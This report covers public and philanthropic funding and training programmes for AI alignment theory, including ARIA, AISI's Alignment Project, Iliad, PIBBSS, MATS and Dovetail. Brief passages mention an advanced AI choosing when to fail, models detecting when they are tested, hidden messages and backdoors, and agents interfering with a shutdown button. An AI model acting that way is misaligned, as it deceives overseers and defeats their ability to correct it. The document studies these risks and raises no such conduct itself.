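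ARIA's latest call is for teams that can build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, using AI to do much of the proving. The teams work in eight-week cycles while a separate group attacks what they build. The call has no final deadline, and ARIA reviews applications every quarter. Each team receives £2.5 million to £3.5 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, so a single team can receive as much as ARIA offered all its theorists for their first year.

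### What theorists can do when their contracts end

ARIA has promised not to change the contracts, funding or objectives of the remaining theory projects. Fifteen were still active in late 2026, around or after the planned end of the second phase that September. But Ammann wrote in May that ARIA had already committed all the money for tools, and the whole programme ends in late 2027. She was considering another call that year, for applications.

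Verification specialists have the best prospects, because cybersecurity teams need people who can state and prove properties of software. Some category theorists could also join these teams, and ARIA runs a service that helps applicants find partners. Theorists who joined would have to work on products in short cycles, though, rather than choose their own problems. A learning theorist like Kosoy would have to change subject almost entirely.

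ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* describes smaller initial grants, of up to £500,000, for speculative research outside the main programmes. Eleven such projects in the same area are about verifying physical things, such as markers hidden inside machine parts. Ammann has a separate portfolio of these grants that could suit theory better. A £500,000 grant would pay for CORAL's two researchers for more than a year.

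When an ARIA project ends, university staff can usually return to teaching and other grants, but independent researchers and small organisations may lose most of their income. Kosoy's group kept going after its ARIA project closed because it had other funders. ARIA has also paid for a fellowship at Dovetail, but a fellowship cannot replace an experienced theorist's salary.

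## What theoretical work do other public and science funders support?

The Alignment Project, run by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is the largest of these funds. It has awarded about £27 million to roughly 60 projects in fields such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science. The Canadian government, Schmidt Sciences and the Cooperative AI Foundation also fund related theory. Most of the known grants went to university researchers in subjects near agent foundations, such as game theory and the mathematics of learning. Very little of the money is known to have gone to agent foundations in the narrow sense.

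### Who pays for the Alignment Project?

AISI launched the project in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. By February 2026 the project had £27 million, or about $36 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That is at least 12 times the annual cost of the whole narrow field.

British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, including ARIA, back the project, along with several philanthropic and venture capital funders. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, which sell AI or computing power, also back it. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it wanted to support conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside the leading AI companies.

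### What AISI wants theorists to prove

AISI divided its research agenda into 11 areas, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. The first five are information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, economics and game theory, probability, and learning theory. AISI chose areas that it thought AI safety researchers underrated. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving (2025), wrote in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* that a core aim was to get more theory experts to work on safety, including people who had never done so.

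Many of the questions about complexity concern debate, a proposed way to train AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. Two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and training rewards the one that the judge finds more truthful and useful. In a recent version, one system (the prover) breaks a difficult claim into simpler ones, and another (the estimator) estimates how likely each is to be true. Theorems show that, under certain assumptions, the prover's claims are correct most of the time once neither system can gain by changing its strategy. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, AISI asks mathematicians to weaken those assumptions, including the assumption that the estimator has considerably more computing power than the prover.

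Another problem is how to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose an AI system gives five arguments that a design is safe, and each argument is four times as likely to turn up if the design is safe as if it isn't. If the arguments are independent, they multiply the odds by 4⁵ = 1,024, so someone who started at even odds should be 99.9 percent confident. If all five rest on the same measurement, they may multiply the odds by only 4, which justifies 80 percent confidence. AISI wants a definition of independence that proofs about debate can rely on and that people can check in practice.

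AISI treats theorems as only one part of the case for a system's safety. A training method might provably produce honest answers 99.9 percent of the time, which still allows 1,000 dishonest answers in a million. Those errors might do little harm if they were random, but AISI points out that a sufficiently advanced system could choose when to fail.

Some of the agenda overlaps with the work of groups in the broad field. AISI asks for a proof of the Alignment Research Center's no-coincidence conjecture. AISI's *Learning Theory* suggests using singular learning theory, the main tool of the research group Timaeus, to map the stages a neural network passes through in training. It also asks whether a network has goals of its own at some of these stages but not others, and whether researchers could detect the change. These questions concern how agents arise, so they belong to agent foundations in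 the broad sense.

A few questions are closer to the narrow field, and one draws directly on Vanessa Kosoy's work. No computer can run Solomonoff's idealised predictor, so proofs about it may not apply to real systems. AISI asks for a more limited set of hypotheses that still favours simple explanations. They should also let a computer find the best plan in time that grows only as a fixed power of the length of their description. Another question is about agents that run programs as part of their thinking and must learn what those programs do. It resembles the problem of logical uncertainty.

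There is also a short entry on "moonshots", which invites new ways of understanding how hard alignment is and recommends a 2025 paper by Alex Appel and Kosoy. It lists no specific problems, whereas the entry on debate lists ten. AISI warned in *Our priority research areas* that the level of detail mostly reflects what its staff and collaborators had worked on, so these counts don't show how important it considers each area.

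Two of AISI's other theoretical areas are further from MIRI's problems. *Economic Theory and Game Theory* is about incentives that lead AI agents to good outcomes even when each acts strategically. *Information Theory and Cryptography* is about the limits on what AI systems can hide from the people who inspect them.

### How AISI chose the projects

AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101 proposals. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants first described their problem in up to 500 words and their planned results and timetable in up to 500 more. AISI planned to announce the outcome of this stage a week after the September 2025 deadline.

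Each shortlisted applicant then worked with an AISI researcher for about four weeks to improve the proposal. These researchers could not sit on the panel that assessed the final versions, because AISI did not want them to judge projects they had helped to design. The project's other funders could also score proposals by their own criteria. Sixty proposals succeeded, about three in five of those on the shortlist but fewer than one in 13 of all applications.

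AISI therefore rejected most applicants on the basis of a short summary. It could not give each of the 800 proposals nearly as much attention as Open Philanthropy had given MIRI's agenda in 2016. A short first stage probably favours theorists whose problems reviewers already recognise, although AISI's own theory experts would have recognised more problems than most reviewers would.

Proposals had to be relevant, feasible, innovative and "actionable", and the team had to be able to deliver. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) confirms that a research paper was an acceptable result and that AISI had no preference between theory and experiments, so the requirement to be actionable did not rule out pure theory.

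### Ten of the awards

The descriptions of the ten awards in the table come from AISI's announcement, Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, Brooks's *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (2026), and a notice from the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Germany. The last two columns are judgements based on these short descriptions.

| Leaders | Subject | Kind of work | About agency? |
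|---|---|---|---|
| Bergemann and Morris | Incentives, information and memory in AI systems | Theory | Yes |
| Van Roy | How training can produce a dangerously misaligned system | Theory | Yes |
| Jin | Guarantees about groups of AI agents | Theory | Yes |
| Duchi, with Van Roy and Johari | Data needed for agents to reflect human preferences | Theory | Partly |
| Kong | Whether corrective training is a trustworthy safeguard | Theory | No |
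| Jiang | Estimating the probability of very rare failures | Theory | No |
| Silverstein and Ganguli | Making the results of training predictable | Mixed | No |
| Kahn | Using simulated physics data to test theories of learning | Mixed | No |
| LawZero | An AI system designed to be safe | Mostly engineering | Partly |
| ELLIS Institute | Whether models can tell that someone is testing them | Experiments | No |

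A team led by economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT is modelling how an AI system adapts to its user's preferences over time, and what trade-offs this creates. They also study memory, which designers can control far more in an AI system than anyone can in a person. For example, a system that forgets every conversation cannot carry out a plan that depends on remembering the last one. The project aims to help designers balance a system's abilities against its safety.

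Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford wants a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned and catastrophically dangerous AI system. Soares and Fallenstein called for the same kind of exact problem statement in 2014, but they started from ideal reasoners rather than the training process.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, also at Stanford, work on a different gap in the theory of training. Many solutions can fit the same data, and it is hard to predict which one today's methods will find. Silverstein helped develop an alternative method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The team will test it at larger scale and try to steer training towards aligned solutions.

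LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which requires at least a working idea of what agency is. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. AISI said its assessment would take conflicts of interest into account.

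### The missing second round

In February 2026, AISI and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* both announced that a second round would open that summer. But AISI's *The Alignment Project* later said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. AISI expected to run other academic grant programmes, but did not name a replacement.

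AISI's *Grants* describes two older schemes, neither of which suits theorists particularly well. The Challenge Fund, launched in March 2025, offers up to £200,000 for work on problems such as cyber-attacks and the misuse of AI. The other, for making society more resilient to AI, closed after AISI chose 20 projects.

The gap matters because the first grants are short. In *How to apply*, AISI expected most projects to last six months to two years, with one year as the default. Many of the theorists will probably need new funding in 2027.

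### Canadian and American researchers

Canada funds its own part of the Alignment Project through CIFAR, a research institute supported by several Canadian governments. The projects led by Zhijing Jin, Linglong Kong, Yonatan Kahn and Bei Jiang each receive $165,000, presumably in Canadian dollars, for one year, and CIFAR may extend them for a second year. These projects brought the total in Canada's AI safety research programme to 16.

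Jin hopes to use game theory to prove limits on how badly a group of AI agents can behave. Jiang, like the Alignment Research Center, is working on failures too rare for ordinary testing to reveal, and plans to use statistical tools developed in other fields for rare events. Three of the four Canadian leaders already held CIFAR chairs in AI, so this money went mainly to people with secure careers.

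Four of the ten awards in the table went to teams led from American universities, but no US public body backs the project. Foreign governments, companies and philanthropists are paying for these teams' work, which an American agency might otherwise have funded.

### Schmidt Sciences and the Cooperative AI Foundation

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic science funder, supports foundational research on the risks of advanced AI through its Science of Trustworthy AI and AI Agents programmes. It is also managing a funding call worth up to $10 million for research on large numbers of interacting AI agents. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) lists the other partners as Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation, with support from Google's charitable arm.

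The call has four priorities: realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, secure infrastructure, and oversight. The second has the most room for theory, since it covers how groups of agents acquire abilities that their members lack and when such groups become unstable. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* lists "emergent agency" among the possible dangers. Explaining when many separate systems amount to a single agent is a problem for agent foundations in the broad sense.

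Applicants could ask for up to $300,000, or for between $300,000 and $1 million, over one or two years. The whole fund would pay for ten grants of $1 million or about 33 of $300,000. Applications closed in August 2026, and the funders planned to decide that autumn.

The Cooperative AI Foundation has supported theorists for longer, and by December 2024 it listed 12 grants worth roughly $3 million in total. The first was $500,000 over several years for Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, which studies the decision theory and game theory that advanced AI systems would need to cooperate. Decision theory is one of MIRI's original subjects, so this grant is probably the closest of the 12 to agent foundations in the narrow sense.

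Joseph Halpern of Cornell University received about $124,000 to find a useful definition of intention, including a group's shared intention. Agents could then signal their intentions and reward or punish one another based on how reliable those signals are. Together the two grants make up about a fifth of the total. Most of the others paid for experiments, benchmarks or methods for training AI systems to cooperate. All 12 grants went to people at universities.

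### How the rules shape who applies

AISI's rules allow independent researchers to apply, but suit people with an employer much better. The lead applicant normally needs an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole grant. Doctoral students can take part, but most cannot lead a project because their universities don't employ them. AISI said it would usually pair independent researchers with an organisation to receive and manage the money. An ordinary fiscal sponsor might not be enough, since it can pass on a grant without employing the researcher.

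AISI's payment terms are harder for a small group than for a university, which can easily cover a delay in payment. AISI pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient has reported on its milestones, and allows a single advance payment only in exceptional cases. Kosoy's group CORAL spends about $33,000 a month. If it reported at the end of each month and AISI paid a month later, CORAL would need about $67,000 of its own money before the first payment arrived. AISI also checks applicants' finances and rejects those that look unstable, so a group with almost no reserves could be rejected before anyone assessed its mathematics.

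The limits on overheads are less of an obstacle. AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* lets an organisation claim overheads of 20 percent of its labour costs without further paperwork, or calculate its own rate and have AISI review it. ARIA's *Eligible expenditure guidance* allows 25 percent of labour costs and 5 percent of other costs. On a project with £200,000 of salaries and £50,000 of other costs, these flat rates give £40,000 under AISI's rules and £52,500 under ARIA's. Either amount might more than cover the overheads of a two-person group working from home, but a large university might prefer to calculate its real costs.

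AISI will not pay for training, setting up a new organisation or unexpected expenses. It expects teams to already have the skills they need, and it told people changing careers that they were less likely to succeed without evidence of relevant work. The grant can pay a new researcher's salary, but it is a poor fit for CORAL's plan to find and train someone. It also could not have paid the legal costs of founding a new institute for MIRI's former theorists.

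The milestones probably influence what theorists propose. If recipients don't finish the agreed work on time and have no good reason, AISI may end the grant or ask for part of the money back. Someone improving a known theorem about debate can manage that risk, but it is greater for someone trying to find the right definition of an agent, who may discover after six months that the question was wrong. ARIA, in contrast, let its theorists change problems partway through.

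These conditions also have advantages. AISI covers all eligible costs, so recipients do not need to find matching donations, whereas Timaeus had to for most of its 2025 award from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The average Alignment Project award, £450,000, would fund CORAL for about 18 months.

### Does the money reach the narrow field?

None of the ten awards in the table is for a problem that MIRI set. This is only weak evidence about the other 50 projects, because universities and funders chose which ones to publicise. Even a random sample of ten would miss the narrow field entirely about 32 percent of the time if six of the 60 projects were in it.

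There is at least one likely exception, AISI's support for Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, though that money may not have come from the Alignment Project. This support and the grant to Conitzer's laboratory show that such funders sometimes support work on or near MIRI's problems, but they don't suggest that this is common.

The rules explain part of this pattern, but AISI's aims probably matter more. It wanted to recruit from established disciplines, and people in the narrow field already worked on alignment. A grant to a complexity theorist may add a researcher to the field rather than keep an existing one there, as a grant to Kosoy does. Adding researchers is the better use of public money only if they stay, and many could return to their old subjects because the grants last one year and there is no second round in 2026.

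## How do the cohort programmes train new theorists?

Three organisations train new theorists in groups: Iliad, Principles of Intelligence and MATS. Iliad specialises in theory and runs a month-long course, the Iliad Intensive. It also supports fellows for about three months of research under a mentor. The other two offer fellowships of similar length in a much wider range of subjects. Iliad taught about 68 people between April and August 2026, more than the 35 to 50 full-time equivalents in the field, broadly defined. However, only one of the course's 19 published modules is about agent foundations in the narrow sense, and it is too early to tell how many participants will become theorists.

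### From a residency to a course and a fellowship

Iliad is a nonprofit that promotes applied mathematics for AI alignment. It started in May 2025, according to Iliad (2026), and by late summer 2026 it had 15 to 20 full-time staff under its executive director, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel. It also runs conferences, is setting up a journal, and hopes to launch research groups like Timaeus and Simplex. Grants probably provide much of its money, since it advertised for a grant writer in June 2026, but the advertisement named no funders.

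Iliad's training programmes grew out of a six-week residency with Principles of Intelligence, planned for January and February 2026 in London. Residents would receive between $6,000 and $15,000, depending on seniority. They would finish with a research proposal, which Iliad would help them submit to funders such as Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the AI Security Institute (AISI). Iliad hoped to secure another six to 24 months of support for each project.

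The call for applications, reposted as *PIBBSS*, listed 35 possible topics. Iliad marked 20 of them as better developed, and residents who chose one of these might join an existing team. The 20 included computational mechanics, training dynamics and debate, but not embedded agency, decision theory or tiling, which are all MIRI subjects. Residents who wanted to work on the MIRI subjects would have had to develop a project largely by themselves, so anyone with only six weeks had a good reason to choose something else.

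Soon afterwards, Iliad replaced the residency with two programmes. The Intensive took over the teaching, while the Fellowship gave researchers three months to produce something substantial. The first Fellowship ran from June to August 2026, again with Principles of Intelligence. People who do well in the Intensive can go on to the Fellowship.

### What the Intensive covers

Iliad accepted 16 of 40 applicants to the first Intensive, in April 2026. Participants spent four weeks in London, studying about 6.5 hours a day, five days a week, through lectures, reading, discussion, mathematical exercises and coding. Each received $5,000 for travel and housing, plus office space and two meals a day.

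Iliad planned 20 modules, one for each day, but the curriculum it later published has 19, plus a list of prerequisites. The last column of the table shows how many modules belong to agent foundations in the broad sense.

| Cluster | Modules | Subjects | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 3 | Introduction; methods at AI companies; learning goals from human behaviour | 0 |
| Learning | 5 | Principles of learning; puzzles of deep learning; singular learning theory; training dynamics; tracing behaviour to training data | 1 |
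| Abstractions and interpretability | 4 | Programming; reverse-engineering networks; computational mechanics; natural latents | 2 |
| Agency | 4 | Reinforcement learning; ideal agents; agent foundations; world models | 3 |
| Safety guarantees | 3 | Debate; hidden messages and backdoors; worst-case interpretability | 0 |

By this count, just under a third of the course covers agent foundations in the broad sense, including one day, or about 5 percent of the course, on agent foundations in the narrow sense.

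The learning cluster begins with three requirements for any powerful learner. The learner's hypotheses must include something close to the truth, it must have enough data to separate the truth from noise, and it must find a good hypothesis in a reasonable time. Solomonoff's idealised predictor meets the first two requirements but fails the third completely. Neural networks seem to meet all three, and classical theory doesn't explain how. The rest of the cluster covers attempts to explain this, including the singular learning theory that Timaeus uses.

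Much of the course follows the research of existing groups. In the computational mechanics module, participants design their own random processes and examine the evidence for the geometric shapes that Simplex looks for inside neural networks. The natural latents module covers the subject John Wentworth and David Lorell research. The debate module includes AISI's prover-estimator protocol.

The module on worst-case interpretability covers how far researchers can trust a simplified description of a neural network. They can prove a limit on the error, but even for simple networks the limit is often too loose to be useful. This is one reason the Alignment Research Center is looking for something between a strict proof and an average over many tests.

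In the agency cluster, participants prove theorems about AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. One theorem shows that AIXI's predictions come to match the environment it acts in, and another that it learns to perform well wherever such learning is possible. These results leave MIRI's problem of embedded agency open, because AIXI is still separate from its environment.

### One day of agent foundations

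The agent foundations module covers coherence arguments, self-trust, tiling agents, logical induction, decision theory and the thermodynamics of optimisation. Participants have little more than an hour for each subject. That is enough to learn the problems and the statements of the main theorems, but hardly enough to start research in the subject.

The part on self-trust relies on Löb's theorem, which is about formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system proves "if P has a proof, then P is true", it also proves P. Suppose an AI system wants to build a successor that acts only after proving, in the same formal system, that its action is safe. To trust the successor, the first system would like to prove that any action with a proof of safety is safe. But if it proved this, then by Löb's theorem it could prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones. A designer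 can avoid this by giving the successor a weaker formal system, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. Abram Demski's work on tiling agents is about the same kind of trust.

Coherence arguments are easier to work through. Suppose an agent prefers painting A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to exchange any painting for one it prefers. It starts with A. A dealer takes A and $1 for C, then C and $1 for B, then B and $1 for A. The agent has its original painting back but is $3 poorer, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

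No utility function can describe this agent. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options, so A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. The course materials concluded from this that any agent that reliably avoids such losses must behave as if it had a utility function.

A reader who had written a critique of such arguments objected to that conclusion in a comment on the materials. The usual counterexample is an agent whose preferences have gaps. For example, an agent might have no preference between a sea trip and a mountain trip, or between the mountain trip and the same sea trip at $10 more, yet prefer the cheaper sea trip to the more expensive one. No utility function fits these preferences, because the mountain trip would need the same number as both sea trips, which need different numbers from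 each other. The agent could lose money by swapping the cheaper sea trip for the mountain trip, then the mountain trip for the more expensive sea trip. It can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up.

Another commenter agreed with the objection but pointed out that many real tasks have a complete ranking of outcomes. For example, a company that wants more profit can compare any two outcomes. The dispute matters for corrigibility because an agent with no preference about when people shut it down might have no reason to interfere with the shutdown button. Iliad's module on ideal agents deals with part of the objection, since it covers what follows from dropping one of the standard assumptions about preferences.

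### Writing the course while teaching it

Around 20 people contributed to the April materials, each in their own speciality, which gave the course depth in subjects that few textbooks cover. But according to Iliad's director of education, contributors finished almost every module two days or less before teaching it. The order of the modules often depended on which staff were available, so participants did not always study subjects in the most sensible sequence.

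Iliad ran the course again in June for about 15 people, and in Berkeley in August for about 37. The August course lasted only three weeks. Iliad then scheduled one course a month from September to November and brought in its research fellows to help teach. Their teaching eases the shortage of teachers and can help them learn the subject, but it takes time from their own research.

If money and demand allow, Iliad wants to run a course in both London and the San Francisco Bay Area every month in 2027. With 37 people per course, it would teach almost 900 people a year, more than the number who worked full-time in technical AI safety in 2025. At $5,000 a person, the allowances alone would cost about $4.4 million, roughly half the annual cost of the broad field.

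### How much mathematics does an applicant need?

Iliad aims the Fellowship at people with a doctorate or postdoctoral experience in mathematics, physics or a related subject, or with equivalent research experience. Iliad later told an applicant that the Fellowship was hard to enter without either substantial mathematical research or a good performance in the Intensive.

The bar for the first Intensive was much lower. An organiser told one person, who had taken undergraduate calculus and probability and taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis, that this would probably have been enough for the April cohort. Someone else asked in the comments on Iliad's *Announcing*, the post that launched both programmes, whether a physics degree and some proof-based mathematics would be enough. They were told yes, with a joke that Claude could fill in the rest.

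These replies are consistent with the Fellowship's requirements, because the Intensive is partly a way for people without a research record to show what they can do. The replies were also informal guesses about mathematical knowledge alone, while Iliad considered research experience, general competence and motivation as well.

Applicants today should not count on getting into these programmes. Iliad reported ten times as many applicants per cohort in September as in April, which implies about 400. Even a class of 40 would admit only one applicant in ten, compared with two in five in April. Iliad's *Announcing* (2026), a later post about the autumn programmes, states that applicants are selected on estimated mathematical strength.

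### Three extra fellowships

Iliad originally planned one autumn Fellowship, from 7 September to 4 December 2026, with a monthly allowance of $6,000 for travel and housing. It then added three more, starting in October, November and December. The October Fellowship lasts 11 weeks. The November and December Fellowships each last 14 weeks, including two weeks that fellows may take off over the holidays.

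Iliad (2026) attributed the expansion to the number and quality of its applicants and to its belief that little time remains before very powerful AI arrives. A similar belief led MIRI's leaders to give up on agent foundations, whereas Iliad's response is to get people started sooner.

Starting sooner helps only if new theorists can keep working afterwards. Fellows are still meant to produce a research proposal, according to *Iliad Fellowships in Applied Mathematics for AI Safety* (Ogar, 2026). A fellow who starts in December finishes in early March 2027. If they then applied to SFF and waited five months, as applicants did in the 2026 round, the money would arrive in August at the earliest. One of SFF's faster Speculation Grants could shorten the gap, but many fellows would probably need savings or another job in the meantime.

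The schedule also puts pressure on Iliad's staff and mentors. All four Fellowships were due to be running at the same time in the first days of December. When the first Fellowship began in June, Iliad was still advertising for a programme director.

### Principles of Intelligence

Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt) used to be called PIBBSS, short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, and its fellowship still uses the old name. Nora Ammann, now at ARIA, founded the organisation. PrincInt's *Connecting scientists* lists the organisation's funders as Open Philanthropy, SFF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Cooperative AI Foundation.

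Iliad looks for mathematicians, while PrincInt looks for researchers who already study complex behaviour in another field, such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, economics or political theory. About 20 fellows take part in PrincInt's summer programme, each with a mentor from AI safety. PrincInt helps them develop a project during the interviews, so they do not need to have one already. Fellows read about the risks of AI in an online group before the programme, and meet other researchers at retreats when it begins and ends.

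PrincInt's 2026 summer fellowship ran from June to September in London and offered $4,000 a month plus help with housing. PrincInt also arranged its first winter fellowship, in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. *PIBBSS Fellowship 2026-2027 ($3,000 stipend)* (Ogar, 2026) does not give a period for the stipend, which is presumably monthly.

A fellow's mentor largely determines whether the work is agent foundations. Vanessa Kosoy signed up as a mentor for summer 2026, so a fellow could work on the learning-theoretic agenda. Other projects are much further from theory. In a track funded by the Cooperative AI Foundation, Aron Vallinder studied how habits of cooperation spread among AI agents that play economic games over many generations. The results may be evidence about how groups of agents behave, but they come from experiments with language models.

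PrincInt also supports people after the fellowship stage. Its affiliate programme pays established researchers $6,000 to $10,000 a month for six to 12 months. PrincInt and the Fields Institute, a mathematical research centre in Toronto, have advertised two-year postdoctoral posts on the mathematical foundations of AI. These posts last much longer than most grants available to theorists.

### Theory at MATS

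MATS originally stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. The programme now covers security and governance as well as alignment, and its mentors include researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Theorists can still train there, since Demski is also a mentor. Participants join a mentor's stream and work on that mentor's problems, rather than taking a general course like Iliad's.

In autumn 2026 MATS moved from two fellowships a year to three. The third lasted ten weeks, mainly in Berkeley and London, and added tracks in biosecurity and in founding organisations. Neither track suits theorists, so theory has probably become a smaller part of MATS, even if the number of theorists has not fallen.

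The terms of the three fellowships differ more than their lengths:

| Fellowship | Length | Monthly payment | Other support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iliad, autumn 2026 | 13 weeks | $6,000 | Mentor; Intensive lectures |
| PIBBSS, summer 2026 | about 3 months | $4,000 | Mentor; help with housing |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 | Mentor; housing, meals, travel; $8,000 a month for computing |

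Iliad's payment is the largest, but fellows must cover travel and housing from it, so a MATS fellow may have more left to live on. MATS also budgets more for each fellow's computing than for their stipend. Most theorists have little use for the computing budget, but fellows who train or test models may depend on it.

Outside funders can pay for particular MATS scholars. The Cooperative AI Foundation spent $34,147 on two people in 2024 and 2025, or about $17,000 each, according to its report *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers*. Jinyeop Song developed a way to measure how much power an AI agent has over its surroundings. Zora Che studied whether language models can judge their own knowledge and predict what others know. Theorists of agency are interested in both power and self-knowledge, although Song and Che studied them by measuring existing models. A donor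 who wanted more theory could sponsor scholars under a theorist in the same way.

### What do graduates do next?

The best public information about what participants do afterwards concerns the PIBBSS Fellowship. PrincInt's *Apply to the Inaugural PIBBSS Winter Research Fellowship* mentions former fellows at Anthropic, AISI, Google, Oxford and Harvard, and others who have started safety organisations. But this is an advertisement, and it gives no numbers. Some fellows might have reached the same employers without the fellowship, and a job at an AI company may not involve theory.

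Song and Che both went on to an extension phase at MATS, where they planned to publish papers. Publication is a reasonable test for experimental projects, but it is harder for theorists to meet. Dovetail, which runs its own theory fellowship, reported that its fellows had produced no papers because they had not yet found any results. It thought that comparable programmes, including PIBBSS, got papers mostly from experimental projects. A funder who compared programmes by number of papers would therefore tend to favour those that train fewer theorists.

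There is still little evidence about Iliad's graduates. Participants in the first Intensive praised it, and one called it "life changing". Iliad's director of education attributed the praise and interest mostly to the course's novelty and Iliad's outreach. People on Dovetail's fellowship also liked the published materials, which suggests that the course is useful even to those who never attended. None of this shows whether participants went on to do research. Iliad's Fellowship is too new to judge by results, and its staff worked out only partway through the summer what they wanted the first fellows to produce. Iliad was trying to hire a director whose duties included following up with former fellows.

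If one in ten of Iliad's first 68 students went on to work full-time on agent foundations in the broad sense, the field would gain about seven people, an increase of 14 to 20 percent. Funding all seven at CORAL's cost per researcher would take about $1.4 million a year.

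## What happens when one researcher trains a few others?

Newcomers training under one researcher usually need about three months to learn the subject, so a typical fellowship ends around the time they could start research. Alex Altair found this when he used $60,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) to pay four part-time fellows starting in autumn 2024. The fellows wrote explanations of other people's work and produced a few small results, but no papers. Altair's group, Dovetail, later received money from ARIA, and its members published at least two papers with new theorems in 2026.

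### Dovetail's first fellows

Altair first led a team in early 2024 at AI Safety Camp, where newcomers work under a project leader. His team studied the agent structure problem, which asks whether anything that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. For example, a chess program that searches ahead and an enormous table listing a good move for every position could play identically, but only the program plans. Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* divides the problem into smaller questions, such as what it means mathematically for one thing to be a model of another. The team spent most of its three months learning about AI safety and agent foundations, which left too little time for research.

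In September 2024 Altair advertised a paid version, offering $25 an hour for about 20 hours of remote work a week over three months. He received 14 applications, interviewed four people and accepted three. The fourth fellow was Alfred Harwood, a physicist who had joined through the camp, according to Dovetail. Altair rejected some applicants because they knew too little mathematics or seemed to be applying for every job connected with AI. He rejected others because they were too advanced for him to help, as he put his own mathematical level at about that of a second-year graduate student.

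By mid-February 2025 the four fellows had earned about $24,000 at $25 an hour, which is about 960 hours of work, or 240 each. Each fellow averaged about 18 hours a week over 13 weeks, slightly less than Altair had planned and equal to only six weeks of full-time work. Altair concluded that newcomers take about three months to get up to speed, so nearly all of this time was training.

Altair's advertisement had given a lower estimate of six weeks, based on the camp. He and Harwood repeated that figure in 2025, but only for learning enough to see how the main ideas relate to the open problems. Newcomers probably need longer before they can solve one of those problems.

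Altair extended the fellowship by four months because he thought people who had already learned the basics were much more likely to find something new. If they kept to the same hours, the whole fellowship would take about 2,240 hours and cost $56,000 in wages. That is roughly one person's full-time work for a year, at less than a third of what CORAL spends per researcher, but this comparison leaves out most of the cost of Altair's own time. LTFF had allowed him to keep the whole grant as salary, but he spent much of it on other people.

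### What they wrote, and why there were no papers

The fellows published four explainers, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces. Altair encouraged explainers because researchers often describe their work badly, and because writing one shows newcomers what they don't yet understand. He accepted that a good explainer takes a long time and might delay new results.

Dovetail's *Our Writings* includes an explainer and a new result about the Good Regulator Theorem. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed in 1970 that anything that controls a system well must in some sense model it, but people still argue about whether their proof shows this. In the new version, the regulator has imperfect information about its surroundings and has to make the outcome as predictable as possible, like a thermostat with an unreliable thermometer.

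The fellows had no papers mainly because they had no results, and unlike people who run experiments, they could not write up whatever a test showed. A professor with an established laboratory might have given each newcomer a small, well-chosen part of a larger project, but Altair had no such laboratory. He thought a more skilled mentor might have got results in the same time. He was open to the argument that aiming for papers would have produced more results, but he did not want to publish papers that would waste readers' time.

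He was unusually frank about doubting his own ability for someone who also wanted more funding. He had produced no results in three years of research, and he couldn't keep up with the technical details of four projects, even those he had assigned. But LTFF had funded him, people kept choosing to work with him, and their anonymous feedback was almost all positive. He treated this as limited evidence, since he had seen other people attract money and collaborators that he thought they didn't use well. On balance, he moved slightly towards leading other people instead of doing his own research.

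The fellows worked on four different subjects because Altair let them follow their interests. The February 2025 programme, *Dovetail's agent foundations fellowship talks & discussion*, includes José Pedro Faustino on agent structure, Daniel C on how minds build concepts, and Dalcy Ku on what can be proved about the structure of systems that some process has selected. Altair later thought some of the fellows would have been just as happy on a shared project. The group met weekly, mostly to report progress, and he wished he had asked for proper presentations within the first few weeks.

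### ARIA's money and the move to Britain

ARIA next funded Dovetail through an opportunity seed, a grant worth up to £500,000. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists 15 of these grants, with Harwood as the lead for Dovetail's. It also lists one to CORAL for Vanessa Kosoy's agenda. That grant was still active after Kosoy's project in the Safeguarded AI programme had closed.

With this money, Dovetail (2025) advertised for about four to six people whom Altair and Harwood would lead together. The fellowship lasted ten weeks, full-time or part-time, and some fellows could stay for a year. It paid the equivalent of £36,000 a year, or about £6,900 for ten full-time weeks. The hourly rate was about £18, close to what the first fellows earned. Dovetail accepted anyone from keen undergraduates to postdocs, provided they were ready for research in graduate-level mathematics.

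After two interviews, Dovetail also paid applicants £200 to spend six to ten hours developing a research proposal, which they then discussed in another hour-long interview. This takes a lot of the leaders' time for each applicant, but it shows them how someone thinks about an open problem, which exam results might not.

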